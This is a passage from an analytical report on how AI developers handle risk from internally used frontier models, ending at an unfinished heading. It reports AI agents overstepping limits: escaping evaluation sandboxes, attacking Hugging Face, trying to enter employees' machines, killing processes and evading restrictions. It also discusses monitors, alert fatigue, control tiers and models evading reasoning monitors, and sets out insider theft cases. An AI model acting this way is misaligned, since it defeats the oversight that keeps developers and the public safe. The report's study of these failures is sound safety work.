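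OpenAI also did not apply the lesson everywhere it was needed. It had learned by early summer that a persistent model could break out of an isolated environment during an evaluation. It used this to improve its monitoring of long internal sessions, but did not extend monitoring to every evaluation in which models used tools. In July, agents in unmonitored evaluations attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI explained in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning because it considered these the most dangerous. This ranking was reasonable before the contest incident but harder to defend afterwards.

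In a large company, one team can easily learn a lesson that other teams don't. For example, the team that maintains an internal coding tool fixes the tool, while a different team with its own software and deadlines runs the hacking tests. For the lesson to reach other teams, someone has to ask where else the same failure could happen and have the authority to make those teams act on the answer.

### When rare failures look normal

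The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can study a warning carefully and still draw the wrong lesson. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, although engineers knew that hot gas could damage the rubber rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets. Engineers first found such damage, which the design was supposed to prevent, after the second shuttle flight in 1981. They analysed it and concluded that the rings had enough margin to fly again. Later flights also returned safely, some with worse damage, and the damage came to seem normal.

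The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it because cold weather could stiffen the rings. Their managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People gradually accept a departure from what they once considered safe because nothing terrible has happened. She found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision had seemed reasonable to the people who made it. An AI company with honest staff and detailed rules could therefore make the same mistake.

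The process could start when people get used to a certain rate of misbehavior. Anthropic was alarmed by how Mythos Preview behaved in early internal use, including attempts to get round restrictions in up to one in 10,000 completions. A few months later, it found such attempts about as often with Mythos 5. If staff use the newer model ten times as much, there will be about ten times as many attempts, but a manager who looks only at the rate will see no change.

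Anthropic publishes the figure, so outsiders can at least object. A stronger protection would be to decide in advance how many attempts would lead the company to restrict the model. NASA's engineers instead reconsidered what was acceptable after each damaged ring, when they had a rocket waiting and a recent flight that had gone well.

The severity ratings in OpenAI's replay carry a similar risk. One of the low-severity actions was an attempt to enter other employees' machines, which failed. Another was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out. OpenAI may be right that little would have been lost even if both had succeeded. But if reviewers base their ratings on the damage done, they will rate attempted break-ins as minor until one succeeds. They could rate what the model tried to do separately from what it achieved.

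People can normalise a failure only after someone has noticed it, but some faults cause no visible trouble, so nobody has a reason to look for them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points to a gap in the automated filters for chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had overlooked for eleven months. Among the company's other admissions, Mowshowitz lists a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Months of ordinary use can fail to reveal that a control is missing, so someone has to test the control itself, for instance by staging a forbidden action and checking whether an alert arrives.

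### Staff who want to get on with their work

The more a company depends on a model, the harder it is to act on a warning about it. If 20 researchers are trying out a model, a manager who sees one worrying session can ask them to go back to the old one for a week. If 2,000 people use it, and some of their experiments work only with that model, the manager needs much better evidence to justify the same request, so the company is less likely to stop even though the warning is just as serious. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August suggest that a company can still stop after its researchers have come to rely heavily on agents, especially if it has other models to offer them.

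A control that slows people down can also become less effective while remaining in place. OpenAI deliberately made its first session monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The company says this has not weakened the safeguards, but that is difficult to judge.

Suppose staff run 10,000 sessions in a week, and ten contain a serious violation. The monitor catches nine of the ten, but it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the harmless sessions, or about 100 times, so only about one alert in 12 is real. After a few weeks, people get used to clicking "continue". If they dismiss half of the real alerts, the company stops only four or five of the ten violations.

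Now suppose the engineers make the monitor less sensitive, so that it flags seven violations and raises 20 false alarms. About a quarter of the alerts are real, and staff take them more seriously. If staff stop 90% of the flagged violations, the company prevents about six, more than it did with the more sensitive monitor.

The same adjustment would make the company less safe if staff had been checking the original alerts properly. To find out whether they were, the company has to measure what staff do when an alert needs action, for example by occasionally staging one, because it can't tell from the number of complaints about interruptions.

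It also matters who decides whether a paused model continues. Under the July arrangement, this was the user, who was usually the person who wanted the work finished. Under OpenAI's August rule for the most serious alerts in training and evaluations, staff should pause the work unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The same rule would suit cases where an agent has tried to obtain someone else's credentials, but it would be too disruptive for every minor alert in an office.

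### A good record and wider privileges

Staff trust a model more when it behaves well, and they then use it in ways that its track record does not cover. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview more freedom and less supervision because it was reliable. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures", but judged the risk from misalignment to be higher than for the model's predecessors.

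A model's record under close checking is weaker evidence of how it will behave with less checking. This is easy to overlook when an engineer has found nothing wrong in the model's last 200 code changes and checking the next 200 equally closely looks like a waste of time. Similarly, a learner driver may have had no accidents in 50 lessons because the instructor used a second brake pedal, so those lessons are weaker evidence of how the learner will drive alone, at night, on a motorway.

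A model's good record is therefore evidence only about the conditions in which the model earned it. A company that wants to remove the reviewer could first let the model work on copies of the files as if nobody would check, then review the results. If the company also wants to give the model access to live customer systems, it should make that change separately. If it makes both changes in the same week and something goes wrong, it won't know which one to reverse.

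The same problem affects arguments about the safety of all of a company's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that it calls Model 2. One of its supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in these. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If that happened, good experience with earlier models would be of little help in judging later ones.

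In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

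If limited capability has kept Anthropic's models from causing a catastrophe, the absence of one is little evidence that the company's controls would stop a more capable model. The company can still learn from smaller failures, because they show what gets past the controls.

Anthropic judged that catastrophic harm from reversible threats inside the company was "likely to be mitigated" if the model's misalignment was known or appeared only in some situations. It judged mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment was severe, undiscovered and affected all of the model's behaviour.

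Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review is more useful as a criticism of Anthropic's reasoning than as an independent measurement of the risk.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had agreed a year earlier that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, in part for the same reason. Those models were much weaker, and limited capability becomes a less reliable reason with each generation. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low.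 But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

How worrying this is depends on what kind of problem AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence, Anthropic could fix its poor operations, but that if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for everyone. Learning from incidents suits the first kind of problem, where a company finds that a monitor is missing and installs one. It is much less suited to a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to defeat the monitor.

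### OpenAI's rules in November 2026

OpenAI had turned many of the year's lessons into a standard procedure by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

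Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use the model with access to the internet and company systems, and OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools. When OpenAI considers releasing the model publicly, it runs more tests and examines the alerts from internal use.

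In this procedure, precaution comes first at each gate, and the company learns from use between the gates. Much depends on the gate before internal use, because a model trained without live internet access can then gain access to both the internet and company systems. Faults that depend on live access will tend to appear only after that point. OpenAI could reduce the risk by adding the two kinds of access one at a time, much as it restored only limited access to the long-running model.

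Most of the measures followed a failure, but people had recommended or used something similar well before:

| Measure in November 2026 | What had gone wrong | What people already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour and monitors before staff use a model | Existing tests missed the long-running model's persistence | Stix and colleagues recommended tests before internal use in April 2025 |
| Monitoring all internal use of tools, and all activity by frontier research models | OpenAI had left some evaluations unmonitored | METR called for better internal monitoring in January 2025 |
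| Training without live internet access | Research models reached the internet in July and September | Security engineers have long kept untrusted programs off networks |
| Stopping a model's output if the stop system itself fails | An automatic shutdown failed in September | Many train brakes come on by themselves if they lose air pressure |
| Having teams of models try to break out | Agents found gaps that engineers had missed | Companies have long paid people to attack their own networks |

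According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the stop system of the same name connects every research job in which a model produces output, and OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail. Engineers designed train brakes to fail safely long before anyone trained an AI model.

The right-hand column looks more impressive in hindsight than it should, because critics recommended many measures in 2025 and it is easy to pick out the ones that later proved necessary. Someone at OpenAI in early 2026 had to choose among dozens of sensible proposals without knowing which failure would come first. But the general danger was known. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether agents inside these companies could escape their control.

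Other lessons would have been much harder to learn without running the model. Few people would have guessed that its memory for instructions helped cause misbehaviour in long sessions, or that it would put a contest's submission rules ahead of an order from its own developer. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone how often a monitor can interrupt researchers before they stop reading its alerts. By using the model, OpenAI learned most about what caused particular failures and how to set particular controls. It depended less on that experience to discover that agents need monitoring, isolation and an off switch.

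That division poses a problem for the learning-first side. The advice to test models and monitor them before internal use had been public for more than a year by July 2026, and OpenAI already had monitors that it could have extended to more of its work. The incidents gave it a reason to accept new security measures that were expensive and held up research. It is hard to imagine a research team volunteering for those delays without an incident. A company that adopts known precautions only after an accident is learning from use, but it could have learned the same thing from published advice.

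OpenAI has since made it harder to ignore a failure. Its November rules let employees flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group. The early guidelines for safety cases that OpenAI published in September cover investigating misalignment incidents, as well as technical safeguards and operational practice. EconoTimes reports that the company has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards. The delays are stronger evidence than a written procedure because the standards changed what the company did.

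## Misuse and leaks by people with inside access

Employees sometimes steal documents, publish the wrong file or abuse their privileges. Developers don't need to run a new model to learn this, whereas OpenAI had to run its long-running model to find out that it forgot instructions. Banks and weapons laboratories have dealt with insider risks for generations, and the usual controls are well known. Need-to-know access lets people see only what their job requires. Two-person approval stops anyone from making a sensitive change alone. Logs record who opened or copied a file, and before an employee leaves the organization, security staff review what that person copied.

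The learning-first argument is weaker when the hazard is a person, because a company can learn most of the lessons from a security manual. Monitoring is also a poor way to learn about theft, because an employee who plans to steal will try to do it when nobody is looking. A month of monitored use therefore mostly reveals honest mistakes.

### Accidents

On 26 March 2026, a month after Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, anyone who knew where to look could read a draft blog post about the model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that the post was in an unsecured store of files, along with details of an invitation-only retreat for chief executives. A researcher counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files there, according to Quartz, and Anthropic blamed human error in setting up an outside publishing tool.

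The leak exposed descriptions of the model but not the model itself. Anthropic then confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was testing the model with early customers and considered it "a step change". Someone had chosen the wrong setting, so the public learned about the model 12 days before the official announcement.

Five days after the first leak, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets* (Ng, 2026) explains that the company had left an internal source map, which programmers use to turn a finished program back into readable code, in the public package. Five days gave the company little time to check every other way it publishes files, but software teams have long used automated checks that reject packages containing internal files.

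An employee of xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, left a private access key in public code on GitHub. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key could have let anyone query private models for two months, including models that appeared to be built for internal data from Elon Musk's companies, such as SpaceX and Tesla. It also worked for several unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for such keys, sent an alert on 2 March 2025, but the key was still valid at the end of April. That July, a US government employee accidentally published another key. KrebsOnSecurity found that it worked for more than four dozen xAI models.

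If xAI's keys had expired every week, the first one would have worked for at most seven days, even if everyone had ignored the alert. The employee would probably have welcomed that control, as is typical of people who leak something by accident, but a thief would look for a way around it.

### Theft

In January 2026, a federal jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that Ding had stolen thousands of pages about AI technology for China's benefit. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that the main thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding uploaded the material to a personal Google Cloud account.

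According to the indictment, Ding copied text into the Notes program on a company laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded those, which helped to avoid immediate detection. The early uploads were in Google's log of Ding's network activity for more than a year and a half, but Google found them only when it searched the log after Ding had resigned. A company that requires logging before it deploys a model should also require that someone review the logs or that software raise an alert.

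An outsider can also steal information that insiders can see. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the hacker reached a forum where employees discussed upcoming products, but not the systems that held the code for GPT or users' data. Keeping those systems separate limited the damage, but it was still greater because so many staff could discuss secrets in one place.

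OpenAI told its staff and board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker had no ties to a government, according to Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*. The public found out from the New York Times in July 2024. An earlier warning could have helped other AI companies.

Some OpenAI employees had been warning about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter, reports that some of them came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

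In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case is still pending. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes a device plugged into the back of a television in a room where people often discussed unpublished research and product plans. OpenAI believes the device had been there for about two days when staff found it on 30 September.

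The engineer had no authority to use the room, which had no security camera. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

People may also apply for jobs at AI companies in order to steal from them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic warned investors that people using false identities had tried to get hired and that it expected more attempts. Anthropic now has strict vetting and staff who monitor insider risk. A company has to vet applicants before giving them access, so there is little dispute that precaution comes first in hiring.

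### Deliberate misuse

Insiders can misuse an AI system without taking anything from it. In February 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's question. For a short time, Grok ignored sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI.

On 14 May, another unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes. xAI required review, but a person could still make the change without it. Programmers commonly use software that blocks any change until a second person approves it, and xAI had three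 months after the first incident to make its review equally hard to avoid.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised further checks and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. xAI also promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change. Publishing prompts is a less familiar but useful control, though it works only if the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

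The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview involved people who were only partly insiders. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, a small group in a private online forum gained access to it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later that they had been using it regularly since. According to The Next Web, they apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one member worked for an outside contractor.

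Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) questioned how well a limited release works as a precaution if people can gain access this way. Anthropic had chosen about 40 organisations to receive the model, but a list of approved organisations protects very little unless the system checks each user who connects. The number of people with access also grows quickly when each organisation brings in its own contractors.

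The table sets out the standard control that would have helped in each case, and what the company did.

| Case | Standard control | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's unpublished files | Keeping new files private until someone publishes them | Closed the store after Fortune called |
| Claude Code's source code | Checking a package's contents automatically before release | Promised new measures after the leak |
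| xAI's first exposed key | Expiring keys and prompt action on alerts | Left the key valid for two months |
| Ding's theft from Google | Alerts for uploads to personal accounts | Searched the old records after Ding resigned |
| The intrusion into OpenAI's messages | Need-to-know access to discussions | Had restricted access to sensitive work by November 2026 |
| The alleged bugging at OpenAI | Locks and cameras for sensitive rooms | Installed a camera within days |
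| Changes to Grok's instructions | Two-person approval that nobody can bypass | Promised stricter review after the second incident |
| Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | Checking each user's identity and permissions | Was investigating two weeks after the access began |

None of these controls required experience with a new model. The cases are a biased sample, since prevented thefts rarely make the news, but they support putting precautions first for this kind of hazard. A gate could also test these controls, for instance by having a trusted employee try to copy a dummy weights file to a personal account.

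### How AI tools weaken old controls

An AI tool can make an old precaution inadequate. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared collection, where anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their work. The collection's size and complexity may have deterred some would-be thieves. AI agents can now search that much material, so an employee could find in a few hours what would once have taken weeks.

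OpenAI responds that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the shared collection does not contain model weights. These controls are an ordinary form of need-to-know access. The agents made them more urgent, but a company could have predicted this if it knew its next model would be good at searching code.

Internal testing tools were another weak point. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), summarising the same Reuters investigation, reports that researchers' changes to these tools did not always go through regular security reviews. OpenAI says it now reviews them periodically, and on 2 November it announced a new round of security tests with an outside company. Tools for testing an unreleased model need some access to it, so a careless change could expose the model to people without permission to use it.

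### Uses that no rule covers

The harder case is an employee who breaks no rule because nobody anticipated the situation. For example, an engineer might try an unreleased model on a free program that thousands of hospitals use, and by evening the model might have found 40 unknown security flaws. Security researchers usually tell a program's maintainers about a flaw privately and give them time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing it. That custom works when a person finds two or three flaws in a month. The volunteers who maintain this program can't fix 40 at once, and until they finish, the company's logs contain ways to break into hospital computers.

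A manager might ask a model to read the team's calendars and messages and predict who is about to resign. The manager may already have permission to open each document, so need-to-know access rules wouldn't prevent this. The model makes it easy to combine the documents and infer private information, a use that the people who set the permissions may never have considered.

The bugging case is the nearest real evidence. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, the accused engineer used an AI tool meant for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Tucker reports that the engineer also used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, including their capacities and calendars. If the charge is true, the engineer broke long-standing rules. But an executive's assistant might ask the same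 questions when arranging a trip, so a ban on asking about executives' travel would mostly hinder assistants.

To tell the two apart, a reviewer needs to know what people in each job normally ask. The company can learn that only by watching use, as the learning-first side would recommend. During a pilot, reviewers could read a sample of sessions each week and write rules for the uses that recur. The people in the sample should know about the reviews, because that is fair and because someone asked to explain an odd request can tell the reviewers what a sensible rule would allow.

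The company still needs a broad rule on the first day. "Ask first if this could affect someone who hasn't agreed to it" would cover both the hospital software and the resignation forecast, even if the person who wrote it had thought of neither. OpenAI dealt with misuse by outside developers more slowly where it had no clear policy, which is a good reason to start with some rule. After a month, the company might replace the broad rule with several narrower ones, such as a limit on how many flaws an employee may look for before the security team agrees to handle them.

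This works only for people who are willing to ask. Most staff mean well, so the detailed rules can wait for experience, but the logs and access limits are needed from the start because a few staff may not mean well.

### What tight access costs

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the bugging case, researchers called for tighter controls on what AI companies' employees can access. Some companies have tightened access considerably. According to Constantin, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices.

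Such measures can slow research. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom AsiaOne quotes, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. Tight access also means fewer testers, and the table shows how much that matters. It applies the formula for rare model failures to thefts as well, which works if people act independently. It assumes that each person with access runs 20 sessions a day and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing something in a year. The theft rate is invented. The last two columns give the time needed for a 95% chance of seeing a model failure at least once.

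| People with access | Chance of a theft in a year | Time to see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions | Time to see a failure that occurs once in a million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 30 working days | 3,000 working days |
| 200 | 2% | 7.5 working days | 750 working days |
| 2,000 | 18% | less than a day | 75 working days |

A company that cuts access from 2,000 people to 200 reduces the risk of theft by about 90%, but takes ten times as long to find the model's failures. The table probably understates this delay, because a small group also tries fewer kinds of work.

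The company doesn't have to give everyone the same access. Staff can use a model through a web page without being able to copy its weights, so the company could let 2,000 people use the model while giving only 20 access to the weights. At the same assumed rate, the chance that one of those 20 steals something in a year is about 0.2%.

Even with that division, someone who can only use the model may misuse it to attack other computers, and an agent that can read internal documents may reveal them to whoever asks. Broad use of a model with strong hacking abilities would require limits on what people can do with it, such as running it only on copies of files.

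Tight access also reduces scrutiny by colleagues. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. The public can't try these models, so insiders are among the few who can disagree with management from direct knowledge. If only the team that built a model may use it, the only people who can do so are those whose work depends on the model's success.

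Secrecy rules can discourage staff from speaking even when they have access. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) linked the violations particularly to work with an outside evaluation organisation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job.

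Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that, according to the researchers' letter, one of them, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

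Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But a company that invites evaluators in knows beforehand that its staff will have to talk to them. It can list the documents staff may share and name someone who will answer quickly when an employee is unsure. Some material needs to stay secret, including details of the insider controls. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes that companies send those details mainly to regulators, in confidence. A clear list would protect secret material while making it safer for an honest employee to report a problem.

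## What company commitments and laws require before internal use

The largest AI developers publish policies for handling dangerous models, and California, New York and the European Union now have rules that call for such policies. These policies and rules were written mainly with public release in mind. None requires a company to get official approval before its staff use a new model, and only a few require particular safeguards to be ready by then.

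### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) bases the timing of safeguards on what a model can do. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying a model that reaches High, which means the model makes an existing danger significantly worse. If a model reaches Critical, meaning it creates a new kind of danger, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release.

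OpenAI classifies a model as High if it can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI then has to secure the weights, and it has to build protection against misuse before outsiders get the model. Staff can use it in the meantime. A model that could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens would be Critical, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

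| Ability | What High means | What OpenAI must have at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helping a beginner make a known weapon | Strong security, plus protection against misuse before external deployment |
| Hacking | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
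| AI self-improvement | Helping each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security |

Only the hacking row sets a condition for use by staff, and the words "large-scale" leave room for a small pilot first.

The last row is surprising, because a model that speeds up AI research does so mainly inside the company. OpenAI can give such a model to every researcher once its security is good enough. A model becomes Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. OpenAI could observe that faster progress only after months of using the model, so any precaution before use depends on recognising that the model is a superhuman research scientist.

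The hacking rule caused a dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the rule's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if the model could also work for long periods without direction. The text supports both readings, because it describes one of the dangers as arising "in conjunction with" such autonomy but lists the safeguards without that condition. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. The ambiguity will matter less as more models that are good at hacking can also work alone for days.

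### Safeguards that nobody had specified

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promised the strictest sequencing for Critical models but did not describe the safeguards. In 2025, it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August 2026. On 18 August, it said that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the document. It confirmed Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and released it to the public two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the released model's protections against harmful hacking as significantly stronger.

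The threshold was useful because it led OpenAI to restrict a valuable model within a day, on evidence that fell short of proof. But OpenAI had to work out much of the required response after the first warning, and only 27 days passed between that warning and public release. The usual argument for learning first is that engineers can adapt safeguards better to a model they have already seen. However, they also have less time to test those safeguards while colleagues wait for the model.

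A threshold also works only if the company knows roughly how capable its model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that got out in July because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since reduced its dependence on such estimates. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Sol is rated only High, so monitoring starts one level earlier than the framework would have required.

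OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards under the framework. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) recommended taking away management's power to overrule the group. That would help only if the group were willing to delay a model its own members were eager to use.

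The companies also told the institute how much of their policies they had put into practice. OpenAI described its framework as published, with "implementation in progress". Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer looks candid in retrospect, and it is a reason to ask which parts of any policy are already in place.

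### A second document for the law

OpenAI published another policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It covers smaller disasters than the older policy, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". The risk in the internal cases is that a model gets round the people and systems overseeing it.

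For covered models, OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve further development and internal use. It then records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date, drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. For example, OpenAI might approve an agent because a monitor can read its reasoning. If a later version does more of its reasoning without writing it down, that justification no longer holds and someone should reconsider the approval.

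OpenAI sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. It calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. A model in the second tier can hide flaws in software so well that they survive expert review, and can evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. In the third tier, no monitoring can reliably detect that the model is escaping human control. Because the tiers describe when a particular safeguard stops working, a company could use them to set rules for internal use, such as barring any second-tier model from writing code for its own monitor.

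OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand for harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns. This is an explicitly learning-first rule in a document that mostly puts assessment first. The rule is reasonable for propaganda, where the effects depend on how millions of people respond, but it would be much less reasonable for a model that might sabotage its successor.

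OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, and OpenAI now names the newer document as that framework. The state would probably have a weaker case if OpenAI broke a stricter promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*.

### Anthropic's policy and the model that arrived the same day

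Anthropic adopted version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell too far behind its models. Version 3 relies more on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that explains what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well its safeguards would prevent one.

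The reports cover public models and any internal model that Anthropic determines adds significant risk. So for most internal models, the policy mainly requires Anthropic to judge whether to report on them, and staff can start using them before Anthropic publishes anything. The 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview, which could have delayed use, was stricter than the policy.

Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview on the day version 3 took effect, which immediately tested the reporting rule. A company is unlikely to determine that a model adds significant risk while it is underestimating that risk, as Anthropic was at the time, so the rule is weakest when a model is riskier than its developer expects.

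In Anthropic's defence, it makes many snapshots of each model, and a full report on every one would be too much to read. It did publish a long, self-critical assessment of Mythos Preview. Its August risk report also included Model 2, which the company had not released, so the rule on internal models has had some effect.

The Future of Life Institute's general advice to Anthropic was to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones tied to risk. For internal use, that could mean requiring a report within two weeks whenever more than 100 employees can use a new model as an agent. The company could apply this threshold before it understands the model, because it would only need to count employees. The rule would sometimes require an uninformative report on a harmless model, but that is a minor drawback.

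The change to the promise to pause drew more criticism. Future of Life Institute reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In some cases, it found, a pause now depended on what competitors did. Anthropic argues in version 3 that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

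That argument is stronger for a long halt in training than for a short delay in internal use. A company that keeps a model from most of its staff for ten more days can continue training it, and loses at most ten days of the model's help relative to its rivals. OpenAI's pauses in August and September show that a company can stop for days or weeks without its competitors' agreement.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

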